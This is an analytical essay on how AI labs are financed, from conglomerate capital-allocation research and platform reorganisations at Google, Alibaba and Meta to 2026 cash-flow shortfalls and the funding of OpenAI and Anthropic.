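DuPont cut investment by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by more than $750 million. The group's holdings of cash and liquid securities rose by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion, and over half of the companies bought back their own shares that year. Schnure found that only two of them, Fina and Zapata, were clearly short of money. He concluded that oil profits had little effect on investment in the other businesses.

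Schnure's evidence is strong against the idea that these companies had to cut, but weaker against the idea that they chose to, because it doesn't explain why their non-oil units fell behind other companies in the same industries. Executives may have used the bad year to stop supporting businesses they already doubted. If so, a parent's large cash pile protects a lab less than it seems to, since companies with plenty of money also cut.

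### What happens to research inside a conglomerate

A headquarters that can take money away at any time may change what researchers attempt, as well as how much they can spend. A researcher with an unusual idea knows far more about it than the executives do, and has a reason to exaggerate its promise if the executives are comparing it with other projects. Executives who expect this may avoid unusual ideas altogether.

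*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) tested this by comparing companies taken over in a friendly merger with companies whose friendly merger fell through. Simply comparing conglomerates with other companies would mislead, because conglomerates may buy companies that have already had their best idea. Seru read news reports on the failed deals and kept those that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. He measured the amount of research by the number of patents, and its novelty by the number of later patents that cited each one.

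After the merger, the novelty of the acquired companies' research fell by about 60% relative to companies that stayed independent. The fall came from mergers into conglomerates. Companies bought by a firm in their own line of business showed no such change, so the upheaval of a merger is unlikely to explain the result. The effect was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its businesses.

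Seru then followed individual inventors. They left at similar rates in both groups, but the impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half in the companies taken over by conglomerates, so keeping the staff didn't preserve the research. Yet the merged companies did no worse in profit or market value, perhaps because the buyers made up for some of the loss through more joint ventures and alliances.

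Koh, Wang and You (2020) dispute how far this applies to conglomerates in general. They confirm that companies become less innovative after a takeover, compared with companies whose deals fell through, but find that research productivity rises after mergers. They also find that conglomerates get more innovation from their research spending than companies with a single business, especially if their businesses use related technology or senior executives coordinate the research. Both conditions describe the platform companies well. These results are compatible with Seru's if conglomerates get more from their research spending but attempt fewer unusual projects.

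DeepMind may fit the pattern Seru found, although it looks like an exception. After Google bought it in 2014, it produced AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its leaders a share of a Nobel Prize. But DeepMind also kept its own management and a good deal of independence for nine years, and according to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralised research budgets. One lab can't settle the question, and patents are a poor measure of AI research because companies publish much of it freely or keep it secret.

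### Google and Alibaba redraw the lines

Google gave up much of that decentralisation in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI group, which had been part of Google Research. The two had built separate language models and competed for researchers and chips. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took charge of the combined lab, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's research, became chief scientist.

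The merger also moved Brain's costs out of Google Services, the segment with Search and YouTube, and Alphabet reports the merged lab's costs at group level. Managers usually dislike expenses that reduce their own business's reported profit, so the change gave the head of Search one less reason to argue for a smaller AI lab. It also left fewer people able to refuse the lab funding.

Stein's argument favours the merger, because two groups doing similar work are about the easiest thing for a headquarters to compare, and duplicated training runs are expensive. Seru's argument counts against it, because in a single lab with a single plan, a researcher whose idea the leadership rejects has nowhere else in the company to take it. Google's later success with Gemini is some evidence for Stein's argument. The loss Seru's argument predicts is much harder to observe, because it would consist of research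 that nobody did.

Alibaba changed its reporting segments in 2026. It created the AI Labs and Applications segment, merged its Chinese and international shopping businesses, and combined its chip designer, T-Head, with the cloud business. Alibaba says the new segments match how its top decision-maker reviews results. The lab had been in a catch-all segment with maps, health care and entertainment, where its losses were harder to see.

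By separating the lab from the cloud business, Alibaba can show investors a profitable AI business that sells computing and a loss-making one that builds models and apps. In the June quarter, the cloud and chip segment had adjusted EBITA of 5.6 billion yuan, while the AI segment lost 13.9 billion. Combined, the two would have lost about 8.2 billion, before any adjustment for sales between them.

Showing the lab's loss separately could discipline the lab, because its executives can no longer use a good quarter at the maps business to hide a bad one of their own. It could also make the lab an easier target for cuts, because profit it helps generate may be counted elsewhere. Alibaba says it wants to link the whole chain from new models to products, and its Qwen app already sends shoppers to Taobao, but the profit from those sales counts as e-commerce.

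### Reality Labs and Meta's second big bet

Meta provides the longest public record of a platform supporting a business that loses money. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the virtual and augmented reality unit's total losses at close to $88 billion by the middle of the year. The unit lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was $443 million, down 6% because Meta sold fewer headsets, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Reality Labs covered about 10% of its costs that quarter, a smaller share than Alibaba's AI segment covered in either of its last two quarters.

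The unit's loss equaled 24% of the operating profit of Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps, or 15% excluding the quarter's large legal settlement. An independent headset maker with this record would have struggled to raise more money. Yang also reports that Meta still expects the unit to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

Internal lobbying doesn't explain Meta's funding of Reality Labs very well. Mark Zuckerberg owns a large stake in Meta, so in Scharfstein and Stein's model he should be relatively unwilling to waste money on a weak division to keep its managers happy. They allow an exception for a pet project that gives the chief executive unusual personal satisfaction. That exception fits Reality Labs better, and because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, other shareholders couldn't stop the spending.

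Investors have compared Reality Labs with AI. After Meta's results in October 2025, Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* called Reality Labs a "scarring" misallocation of capital and said investors were again doubting how Meta allocates money, this time to AI. The analyst was less pessimistic than investors and saw AI as a reason for higher advert prices.

Meta can use AI chips to rank adverts or rent them to others, while unsold virtual reality headsets are worth very little. But both bets seem to rest on a belief that Meta has to own the next technology. Zuckerberg presented virtual reality partly as a defence, because Meta reaches its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control. A company can sincerely hold that belief and still spend tens of billions of dollars on the wrong technology, or on the right one ten years too early.

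Within AI, Meta has been much quicker to move resources. In June 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs. He chose Alexandr Wang to run it, whose data company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a 49% stake for about $14 billion. The new organisation absorbed FAIR, the research group Meta had set up in 2013 for longer-term work. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the newly hired group building its largest models. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, soon left to start a company.

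A week after the cuts, Zuckerberg said in Meta's results announcement that the new lab was "off to a great start" (Meta, 2025). Meta's revenue had grown 26% over the year, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain the cuts. Winner-picking does explain them, because headquarters took staff from projects it rated lower and backed the one it rated highest, faster than any outside investor could have. Lobbying could explain them too, because the recent recruits had the best outside offers and the older group had less bargaining power. The launch of Muse Wonder in 2026 suggests that the new team was competent, but it gives little evidence about whether FAIR's work would have been worth more in the long run.

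### What happens to the lab if the core business weakens

The record so far mostly suggests that a bad year in advertising or shopping does not endanger AI labs. It would if platforms treated labs the way the oil companies treated their side businesses, because labs need large subsidies and the oil companies made the deepest cuts to units that needed them.

In 2022, Meta's advertising business had its worst year since the company went public. Its apps' operating profit fell by about a quarter, from $56.9 billion to $42.7 billion, and Meta laid off 11,000 people. Yet the loss at Reality Labs grew from $10.2 billion to $13.7 billion. At Alibaba, profit outside the AI segment fell by about 70% between the second and third quarters of 2025, as the company spent heavily on rapid delivery. The AI segment's costs still stayed at a little over 6 billion yuan. By the second quarter of 2026, those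 costs had nearly tripled, even though e-commerce profit was 1% lower than a year before.

These cases are weaker tests than the oil price fall, because Alibaba chose to spend the money on delivery and both companies had large reserves. The protection also didn't extend to all research. In 2023, while still cutting jobs, Meta disbanded a small team that used language models to predict the structure of proteins. In a bad year, a project close to the chief executive's plans seems fairly safe, and much safer than research that no product depends on.

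AI also differs from department stores and chemical plants because executives see it as a threat to the core business. Take an invented platform that earns 60 a year from adverts and has a lab that loses 10. Suppose that without the lab, rival chatbots would take a fifth of the advertising profit, and that the lab prevents all of this. It then saves 12 and is worth keeping, despite losing money every year. What happens next depends on why the core business weakens:

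| Situation | Advertising profit with the lab | Share at risk without it | Profit the lab protects | Lab's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 60 | 20% | 12 | 10 |
| Recession | 40 | 20% | 8 | 10 |
| Users start leaving for chatbots | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |

In a long recession, the lab is no longer worth its cost, so headquarters has a reason to cut it, as the oil companies did. If profit falls by the same amount because users are leaving for chatbots, the lab becomes more valuable just as the money to pay for it runs down. The platform would then probably cut almost everything else first. Khanna and Tice found a loosely similar pattern among American retailers facing new competition from Wal-Mart. Companies that owned discount stores alongside other kinds of shop adjusted their investment to each business's profitability more than companies with only discount stores did, so a headquarters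 under threat can respond sensibly. But those executives could see how much each kind of shop earned. Platform executives have to guess what share of advertising profit is at risk from chatbots, and the lab's managers benefit if the guess is high.

Headquarters can also limit a lab by rationing its computing capacity instead of cutting its budget. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that the Muse assistant was not yet profitable because it needs so much computing, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026). The computing demand was also one reason Meta had launched Muse only in the United States and Canada. He expects Muse to become much cheaper to run in 2027 and to earn small fees on purchases it arranges. Until then, each chip that serves Muse is one that Meta can't use to train the next model or choose adverts, and executives can move chips between these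 uses without announcing any cut.

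## When the platforms' own cash no longer covers the spending

From July to September 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Tencent and Alibaba all had negative free cash flow. The cash coming in no longer covered their spending, so they had to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure paid | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $24.5 billion |
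| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Tencent | 2.6 billion yuan | 65.1 billion yuan | −69.1 billion yuan (about −$10.3 billion) | 58.5 billion yuan |
| Alibaba | 15.7 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan | −34.5 billion yuan (about −$5.1 billion) | −21.8 billion yuan |

The dollar amounts use 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's September-quarter results. The Tencent and Alibaba rows don't add up exactly because Tencent also subtracts 4.6 billion yuan for media content and 2.0 billion for lease payments, and Alibaba makes a small adjustment. Meta's operating cash is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row, which appear in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

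### What moved each figure

Meta's operating cash rose by roughly $3 billion over the year, while its capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Its settlement with US states will cost it about $18 billion over the next decade, Gerut reports, and Meta has probably yet to pay most of that. A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case. Meta plans to appeal, but if it lost, the penalty would use up more than two months of operating cash.

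Alphabet's operating profit rose 30%, but its operating cash flow fell 13%, mainly because of changes in working capital, the money tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and the like. These changes took $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had added $3.8 billion again, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Part of the money went into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. As Rijo points out, Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and unsold systems are the most likely explanation.

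Working capital can recover within a quarter or two, but the rise in capital expenditure looks more lasting. In each of the last five quarters, Alphabet's capital expenditure has been roughly double that of the same quarter a year earlier, and it now exceeds the operating profit of Google Services. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. Even with last year's working capital, operating cash in the third quarter would only just have reached the bottom of that range.

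Tencent had the largest outflow of the four, and its operating cash nearly disappeared because it paid suppliers in advance for computing capacity. According to Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026), Tencent says its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan without these prepayments, which implies they came to about 86 billion yuan. Tencent says it will use the capacity to upgrade its Hy models, run its WorkBuddy agent, add AI to other products and serve cloud customers.

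Excluding the prepayments overstates Tencent's free cash flow, because Tencent will need more computing when this batch runs out, while counting them all in one quarter understates it. If the prepayments bought one year of computing, the cost would be 21.5 billion yuan a quarter and free cash flow would be about −4.6 billion. If they bought two years, free cash flow would be about +6 billion. Tencent's underlying free cash flow is therefore probably close to zero, well below the 58.5 billion yuan that Tencent (2025) reported a year earlier.

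Tencent reported capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in its results announcement but paid out only 65.1 billion, probably because a company can record equipment when it arrives and pay for it later. The larger figure is 527% higher than a year earlier, when spending was unusually low. Over nine months, the increase was 179%. Neither figure seems to include the prepayments. Adding them to the 65.1 billion gives about 151 billion yuan ($22.5 billion), which is a better guide to the cash Tencent committed in the quarter.

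Alibaba was the seller in the same kind of deal. Chen reports that its free cash flow benefited from customers paying in advance for cloud services and from smaller losses in rapid delivery. Operating cash rose 55%, but capital expenditure rose 60%. Alibaba attributes the increase in spending to faster expansion, more expensive chip components, the timing of purchases and more general-purpose processors, which it expects customers to need for AI agents. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026) shows that Alibaba's free cash flow was also negative a year earlier, so its shortfall is the least sudden of the four. The latest outflow was smaller than the 44.7 billion yuan reported for the June quarter.

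### Where the outside money comes from

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, four and a half times what it needed to close the gap. It bought back no shares and was evidently preparing for larger bills. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet had already announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.

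That month Alphabet also offered preferred shares that pay a fixed dividend and must later convert into ordinary shares (Alphabet, 2026). In May it had sold about 576 billion yen of notes in Japan, according to a company filing (Alphabet, 2026). The same filing lists notes that pay 6.125% a year and fall due in 2126, a century-long term that few companies could get from lenders.

Alibaba raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, about $10 billion, by selling new shares in August. Rao reports that the company will spend all of it on AI, mainly on infrastructure. The sale brought in a little under 90% of the cash Alibaba lost in the June and September quarters combined.

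Tencent has mostly used its savings. In September 2025, its cash and liquid investments exceeded its borrowings by 102.4 billion yuan. That surplus had fallen to 58.2 billion by June 2026, and by the end of September 2026 Tencent had net debt of 13.7 billion. The debt is less than 25% of one quarter's operating profit, so it isn't a sign of distress. But Tencent couldn't sustain the third quarter's decline for many more quarters without raising money.

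ByteDance doesn't publish its cash flow. ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) cites a report that banks have lent it about $30 billion, its largest loan to date. That is close to its capital budget for the year. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, cites two people who put the budget at more than 200 billion yuan, up from a preliminary 160 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive. ByteDance's reported net profit of $20 billion in half a year should have covered that budget. Either its plans have grown since May or it wants the cash before it needs it.

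Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026, nearly three times as much as at the end of 2024. It sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 alone. That month it also arranged for other investors to pay for most of Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, in a deal that kept the debt off Meta's own balance sheet. It works like this:

1. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of a separate company that is building the campus. Meta owns the other 20%.
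2. The investors' side raises most of the roughly $27 billion cost from bond buyers.
3. Meta rents the campus for four years at first, with options to renew.
4. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the owners for part of any fall in the campus's value.

Most of the construction cost therefore stays out of Meta's capital expenditure, though Meta still buys the chips. Meta pays rent only once the buildings are ready, so during construction its free cash flow is higher than if it built the campus itself. The bond buyers receive about 6.6% a year, roughly a percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that month. In return for the higher cost, Meta can stop renting the campus, though the guarantee would make that expensive.

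According to Gerut, Meta also plans to create a new class of stock and to move money from Reality Labs to AI.

### Platform profit as security for loans

In all these deals, profits from advertising, shopping and games are paying for AI in a second way. Besides supplying the lab with cash, they now help the company borrow cheaply, because lenders are reassured that it can repay them even if the AI investment fails.

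A simple model shows how much this is worth. A lender wants to earn on average what it would earn on a safe government bond. Write f for the safe interest rate, p for the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, k for the amount the lender recovers from each dollar after a default and r for the rate it charges. The lender breaks even when

- (1 − p)(1 + r) + pk = 1 + f

Suppose a platform company and an independent lab each borrow $50 billion for data centres. The risk-free interest rate is 4%, and the lender would recover 40 cents on the dollar if either borrower defaulted.

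| | Platform company | Loss-making lab |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result per year | +$60 billion | −$10 billion |
| Chance of default per year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Interest rate | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Interest in the first year | $2.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Debt after five years | $50 billion | $71 billion |

The platform saves about $1.7 billion of interest in the first year. The debt after five years, shown in the last row, matters more. The platform pays its interest out of profit and still owes $50 billion. The lab has no profit, so if it borrows the interest as well, its debt grows by more than 40% over the five years, and none of the increase pays for chips. A lab could raise the money from shareholders instead, but they would also want to be paid for the risk.

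A lab inside a platform company benefits from the cheaper loan, though segment accounts don't list this benefit separately. The risk remains, however. Suppose the AI investment fails completely and the data centres sell for $20 billion. The independent lab's lenders would lose $30 billion. The platform's lenders would lose nothing because the platform would repay them from its other profits, leaving its shareholders to bear the $30 billion loss.

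New shares also depend on the platform's profits, because they give the buyer a claim on those profits. Luke Lango, a technology analyst whom Gerut quotes, complained that Alphabet was paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". That cash belonged to shareholders too, but investors can now refuse to fund the spending by not buying the new shares.

Debt also makes a platform's costs harder to cut. The oil companies in Lamont's study could cut investment in their side businesses within a year of the fall in oil prices. A platform that has borrowed to build a data centre has to pay interest whether or not the data centre is useful, and lease guarantees have a similar effect. If advertising profit fell sharply, the platform would have less cash just as lenders became warier of it. Its support for a lab would then be weaker than earlier downturns suggest, because Meta had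 very little debt to service in 2022.

### How investors reacted

Investors' reactions haven't depended on negative cash flow alone. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day it reported, but Alphabet's fell more than 11%, cutting its market value by over $280 billion, which is more than it plans to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026.

The core businesses probably explain the difference. Meta's revenue beat forecasts. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts expected and down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors was satisfied with the cloud business but wrote that "the problem is everything else". He said investors feared that AI was eating into Google's main business. If Alphabet's lenders and shareholders are relying on search profit, a slowdown in search should worry them more than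 one quarter's cash flow.

Other explanations are possible. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought the cloud results mattered more than the weak search figure. Lango thought investors were overreacting to Alphabet's paper loss on its SpaceX stake, but he also believed they disliked how the company was paying for AI.

Investors reacted less favorably to the Chinese companies' results. Now Finance's *【阿里】上季經調整盈利飆92% 負自由現金流擴大 盤前升4%後轉跌* (2026) reports that Alibaba's American shares rose more than 4% before trading opened and then fell. The site's headlines that day reported that Tencent had fallen 7% after its results and that both companies' shares were at their lowest in a year. Hong Kong's main share index was also falling, and Alibaba's adjusted profit had missed forecasts, so it's hard to say how much AI spending contributed to the declines.

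None of the reactions has yet forced a visible change of plan. Alphabet confirmed its spending forecast on the day its shares fell.

### What the companies promise for 2027 and 2028

| Company | Capital expenditure in 2026 | After 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion, raised from $180–190 billion | Higher in 2027; one forecast is $300 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion, raised from $130–145 billion | "Substantial" investment, no range yet |
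| Alibaba | Part of a plan for more than 380 billion yuan over three years | Heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028 |
| ByteDance | More than 200 billion yuan, according to press reports | Unknown |

Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies' infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If she is roughly right, the platforms will need outside money for at least another year, unless their operating cash grows very quickly.

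Only Alibaba has said when it expects its shortfall to end. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as the company's chip designer, T-Head, supplies more of its computing. If cash keeps flowing out at the average rate of the last two quarters, Alibaba will use about 280 billion yuan over the seven quarters until then. It had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments in June, before the share sale, so it could probably cover that outflow. But debts offset some of that money, and Wu says the heaviest spending is still to come.

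Wu also told investors that Alibaba may lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan because rules on computing are changing around the world. He said new export controls would affect products and supplies in 2027. He expects cloud revenue to grow 30% to 45% that year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

These statements make the 2028 forecast harder to interpret. Alibaba's cash flow could turn positive because its data centres are earning well, or because it can't get enough chips to keep spending. Investors might welcome either, but the second would mean Alibaba had less capacity for training and running models than it wanted. To tell them apart, outsiders will have to check whether operating cash is rising or capital expenditure is falling.

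Depreciation may reduce profit even after cash flow recovers. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is on servers. On a budget of $200 billion, that is $120 billion of servers, or $20 billion of depreciation a year over a six-year life. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, or about $33 billion a year, so the 2026 servers would eventually raise annual depreciation by about 60%. Depreciation on older servers will end over the same period, but those servers cost much less.

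### How much of the building is for frontier models

Capital expenditure includes everything the companies build, and most of it may have little to do with training new models, so these shortfalls don't measure what frontier AI costs. Alphabet's split between servers (60%) and data centres and networks (40%) doesn't show how much goes to training, because training a model, answering a chatbot's users and serving a cloud customer all need both.

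A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 AI chips, at $40,000 a chip including its share of the building and network, would cost $4 billion. If the cluster lasts six years, a training run that occupies it for three months uses up one twenty-fourth of its life, or about $170 million. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter would buy nearly 13 such clusters. A lab needs many experiments for every model it releases, and its largest runs may need several clusters at once, but a company building at this rate must have other uses in mind.

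Renting out computing is the most obvious way to bring in more money. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Anthropic, a direct rival of Google's own lab, is one of Google Cloud's large customers for AI chips. Alibaba says demand for its cloud comes from AI labs that train and run models, as well as carmakers, robotics firms, banks and biotechnology companies. Tencent has given more of its computing to customers who rent chips or pay to use models.

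Alphabet's own cash would cover the rest of its capital expenditure if about $20 billion of the $51.4 billion, or 39%, were for cloud customers. That share is larger than the 18% shortfall because, without the cloud business, Alphabet would also lose the cash that cloud brings in. Subtracting the segment's operating profit of $11.1 billion leaves about $31 billion of operating cash for everything else. The true threshold is somewhat higher than 39%, because cloud's cash earnings before depreciation exceed its operating profit. The cloud business is growing fast and needs a lot of equipment, so its share of the spending may well be above the threshold. In that case, Alphabet is borrowing to expand a profitable rental business, and Search and YouTube could still pay for Gemini.

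The same argument is weaker for Tencent, which lists its own models and products first among the uses of its prepaid computing. At Alibaba, the shortfall equals 68% of capital expenditure. Outside customers could account for that share of the spending, but Alibaba doesn't say how much of its new capacity goes to them and how much to Qwen.

Meta has no large cloud business, so nearly everything it builds is for its own apps, its assistant and its lab. Of the four, it has the smallest shortfall but the closest link between outside money and its own AI. Even so, its lab is becoming harder to separate from its advertising business. EconoTimes reports that Meta has begun using its Muse models to analyse the content of posts and adverts, a job that older systems used to do. In offline tests, the new models did it better and cut the cost of processing each item by more than 80%. Meta hasn't said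 whether it is saving that much in live use.

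## How labs without a platform are financed

OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside money from the start, because neither had an older business whose profits could cover its losses. At first both sold shares privately. Anthropic then listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had not listed by early December. It filed confidential papers in June and is still preparing to list, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

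| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.45 billion in January–June 2026 |
| Computing promised or planned | $665–856 billion, depending on the report | $895 billion |
| Largest shareholder among cloud companies | Microsoft | Amazon |

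### Paying for a lab in stages

Investors rarely give a young company all the money it will need. The company sells new shares in a funding round, spends the money over a year or two, and has to show progress before investors will fund the next one.

Suppose a lab needs $10 million to test an idea and another $40 million to turn it into a product worth $180 million. The test has a one-in-four chance of success. On average, investors would make:

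- paying everything at the start: 0.25 × 180 − 50 = −$5 million
- paying in stages: 0.25 × (180 − 40) − 10 = +$25 million

The $30 million difference is the second payment, which investors avoid in three cases out of four.

Raising money in stages can also help a lab's owners if the lab does well. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Caproasia. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got 6.7% of the company. At February's valuation, the same money would have bought them nearly 15%.

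An investor can also pay in stages. Caproasia reports that Alphabet's $40 billion investment in Anthropic, announced in April, consisted of $10 billion immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. In February, Amazon similarly promised OpenAI $50 billion, of which $35 billion was conditional.

A platform can also fund its lab in stages, and it can revise its funding decisions at any time. Outside investors can refuse to make the next payment, but they can't take back money they have already paid. An independent lab may therefore have a more secure budget than a lab inside a platform for a while after a large funding round.

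### How long OpenAI's cash would last

A company's runway is the time until its cash runs out if it raises no more:

- runway in months = cash ÷ net cash spent per month

OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. It had used $3.7 billion in the previous three months. At that rate, the money would have lasted almost five years.

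OpenAI's spending has since risen sharply. It now expects to use $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*, describes. The calculation then becomes:

- cash used from April to December 2026: 45 − 3.7 = $41.3 billion
- cash left at the end of 2026: 73 − 41.3 = $31.7 billion
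- cash used per month in 2027: 40 ÷ 12 = $3.33 billion
- months left after 2026: 31.7 ÷ 3.33 = 9.5

On this forecast, the same $73 billion lasts about 18 months and runs out in October 2027.

Both results leave out money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI's cash rose by about $33 billion in the first quarter after it used $3.7 billion, so about $37 billion must have come in. The funding round it completed that quarter was worth $122 billion, according to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026). If all the new cash came from that round, about $85 billion was still unpaid. Receiving all of it would extend the runway to late 2029, but part of it was conditional.

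In June, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, which raises the two-year total only from $82 billion to $85 billion but moves much of the spending into the first year. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company has cut its target for new fundraising to $20 billion, which would cover six months at the 2027 rate.

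### Where OpenAI's losses come from

A lab's runway depends on how much cash it uses, which can be much less than its losses. In the first quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion, two and a half times the cash it used. More than $2.3 billion of that loss was share awards to staff, which used no cash.

Share awards also explain why reports of OpenAI's third-quarter loss differ. The company told investors that it had lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis. That figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share awards, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the operating loss reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

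Most of the loss comes from developing models. In the first quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion serving customers, mainly on inference. That left $2.2 billion to cover research and development, which cost $8.6 billion. If OpenAI had stopped training new models, it might have come close to breaking even for a few months, until customers left for better ones.

OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its losses. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while the adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

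Reports of OpenAI's future computing bill vary because they measure different things. OpenAI told shareholders that it had promised to pay cloud companies about $665 billion up to 2030. A later presentation to investors gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would use $278 billion of cash, so it expected customers to pay for most of the computing.

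### Anthropic and its landlords

Anthropic's operating results have improved much faster. The 2025 figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 figures come from an amended securities filing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers in detail.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion |
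| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

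Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but hardly any of that was spending. The company had borrowed from investors through notes that they could exchange for shares. Accountants treat such notes as debt, and the debt grows when the shares become more valuable. If a $1 billion note converts into shares now worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss without paying out any cash. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 had a similar cause.

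Anthropic's cash flow looks strong partly because other companies build its data centres. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and capital expenditure was $482 million, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter alone, and some of that paid for equipment that Anthropic rents.

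Anthropic avoids construction costs by renting, but it commits itself to years of payments. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Short contracts would be easier to leave, but they are expensive, as the third quarter showed.

Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in an earlier version of the filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of that amount, or $441 billion. Anthropic then had $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, and it received another $117.6 billion, before fees, from its listing and a private share sale on the same terms. Together, these sums would cover a little over half of the $441 billion without any further revenue. Anthropic is in no immediate danger with revenue at its present level, but many of its largest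 customers have no long-term contract and could leave much faster than Anthropic could get out of its data-centre contracts.

### The cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic

When Anthropic went public, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
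| Value of shares at the listing price | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the company | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Amazon also has notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%, though a cap currently prevents it from converting them all.

These shares carry no votes. Anthropic's founders control the company through a special share. Non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and generally gain a vote when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

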